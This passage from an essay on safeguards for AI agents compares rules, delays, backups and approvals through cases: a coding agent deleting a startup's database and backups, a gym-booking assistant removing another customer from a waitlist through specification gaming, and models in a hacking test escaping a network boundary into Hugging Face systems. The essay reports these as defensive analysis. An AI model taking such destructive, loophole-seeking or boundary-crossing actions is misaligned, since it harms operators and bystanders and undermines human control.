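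According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane complained that Railway's system required no confirmation, and PocketOS began to rebuild what it could by hand. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* notes that some details come from the chatbot's own account, which may be unreliable. It also reports that the company eventually got the data back.

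A limit on the number of deletions would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in a single deletion. Knight's loss came from millions of small orders, so a running total could have stopped it early. There was also no need to hurry at PocketOS, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone needed the volume deleted that day.

The gym-booking assistant went wrong in a different way. It achieved what its user had asked for, but it booked too early and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) connects the incident with "specification gaming", in which an agent technically achieves its goal through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intention.

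The user's approval would have been a weak safeguard here, because the user stood to gain from the removal. The decision belonged to the gym or the other customer. In the PocketOS case, by contrast, the company that gave the agent its task also lost its data, so it had a strong reason to refuse approval.

The table shows what could have prevented or repaired the harm in each case.

| Control | PocketOS | Gym booking |
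|---|---|---|
| Rule | The web-address credential cannot delete storage, and test credentials cannot reach live data | The booking system refuses early bookings and changes to other customers' entries |
| Delay | The provider hides a deleted volume for a week before erasing it | A removal takes effect only after the affected customer has had time to object |
| Backup | A recent copy sits on separate storage that the agent's credentials cannot reach | The gym keeps a copy of the waiting list and can restore the customer's place before the class |
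| Approval | The owner confirms the deletion on a separate device | The affected customer or a member of staff confirms the removal |

The rules would have been the best protection for the gym, because they are simple and apply to every customer, with or without an AI assistant. They have to run on the gym's server. If the app on the user's phone only hides the later dates, an agent that contacts the server directly can still book them.

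For PocketOS, the week's delay would have been the control most tolerant of mistakes, since it works even if somebody issues a credential with too many permissions. The agent must not be able to end the delay early, and a person has to give the approval. If Railway had only asked for the volume's name to confirm the deletion, the agent could have supplied it.

In a commentary for SC Media, Etay Maor of Cato Networks argues that deleting data, moving money or changing access should always trigger an extra check, even when an agent has authenticated and appears to be behaving normally. His company sells security products, but the PocketOS case supports his advice.

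Limits also fail if an agent can break the software that enforces them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI asked a combination of models to complete a benchmark of their hacking ability. To get the solution, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software OpenAI hosted, connected to the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards it uses in normal deployment, but the models still had to get past a network boundary.

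The Australian Signals Directorate recommends overlapping controls for such agents. As with a second model, the overlap helps only if the controls do not share a weakness. Two firewalls running the same faulty software may let the same attack through, while a machine with no network connection does not depend on a firewall.

### When limits are enough

Automatic limits can replace a person's approval if four conditions hold together:

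- The loss has a ceiling that the people who would bear it can accept. A daily payment limit provides one for money.
- The system has a known safe state and can reach it without the model. A broker can stop sending orders, and the reactor can cool down.
- Software detects trouble and acts before the loss reaches the ceiling. Knight's staff noticed the growing position at the opening, but the orders continued for 45 minutes.
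- Staff have shown that they can reverse the action. PocketOS had backups, but the command that deleted the database deleted them too.

A company can test these conditions before it lets a model act alone. It can send a false order to the limit, disconnect a sensor or restore a backup onto an empty machine, and time what happens. If restoring the data takes three days and the business can survive only one day without it, the deletion is not reversible in practice.

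Reversibility also depends on who is affected. The company can reconnect a server after 20 minutes, but a customer who missed an urgent message during that time may not be able to undo the harm. The ceiling has to include such losses, or the company will call an action safe because the harm falls on other people.

When a condition fails, the company can often change the task. A delay gives a reviewer time to stop a deletion, and smaller batches reduce the largest possible loss. A model can recommend a new setting for a chemical pump while an ordinary controller with fixed bounds keeps running the pump. These changes sacrifice some speed or efficiency, which matters less if the action was never urgent.

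The hardest cases are urgent and have no safe state. If a hospital loses part of its power supply, some equipment has to go without, and doctors may have only seconds to choose which. The critics have the better argument here, because no limit can make a model's choice harmless. Doctors and engineers can rank the equipment before an emergency, and an ordinary switch can apply their ranking without a model.
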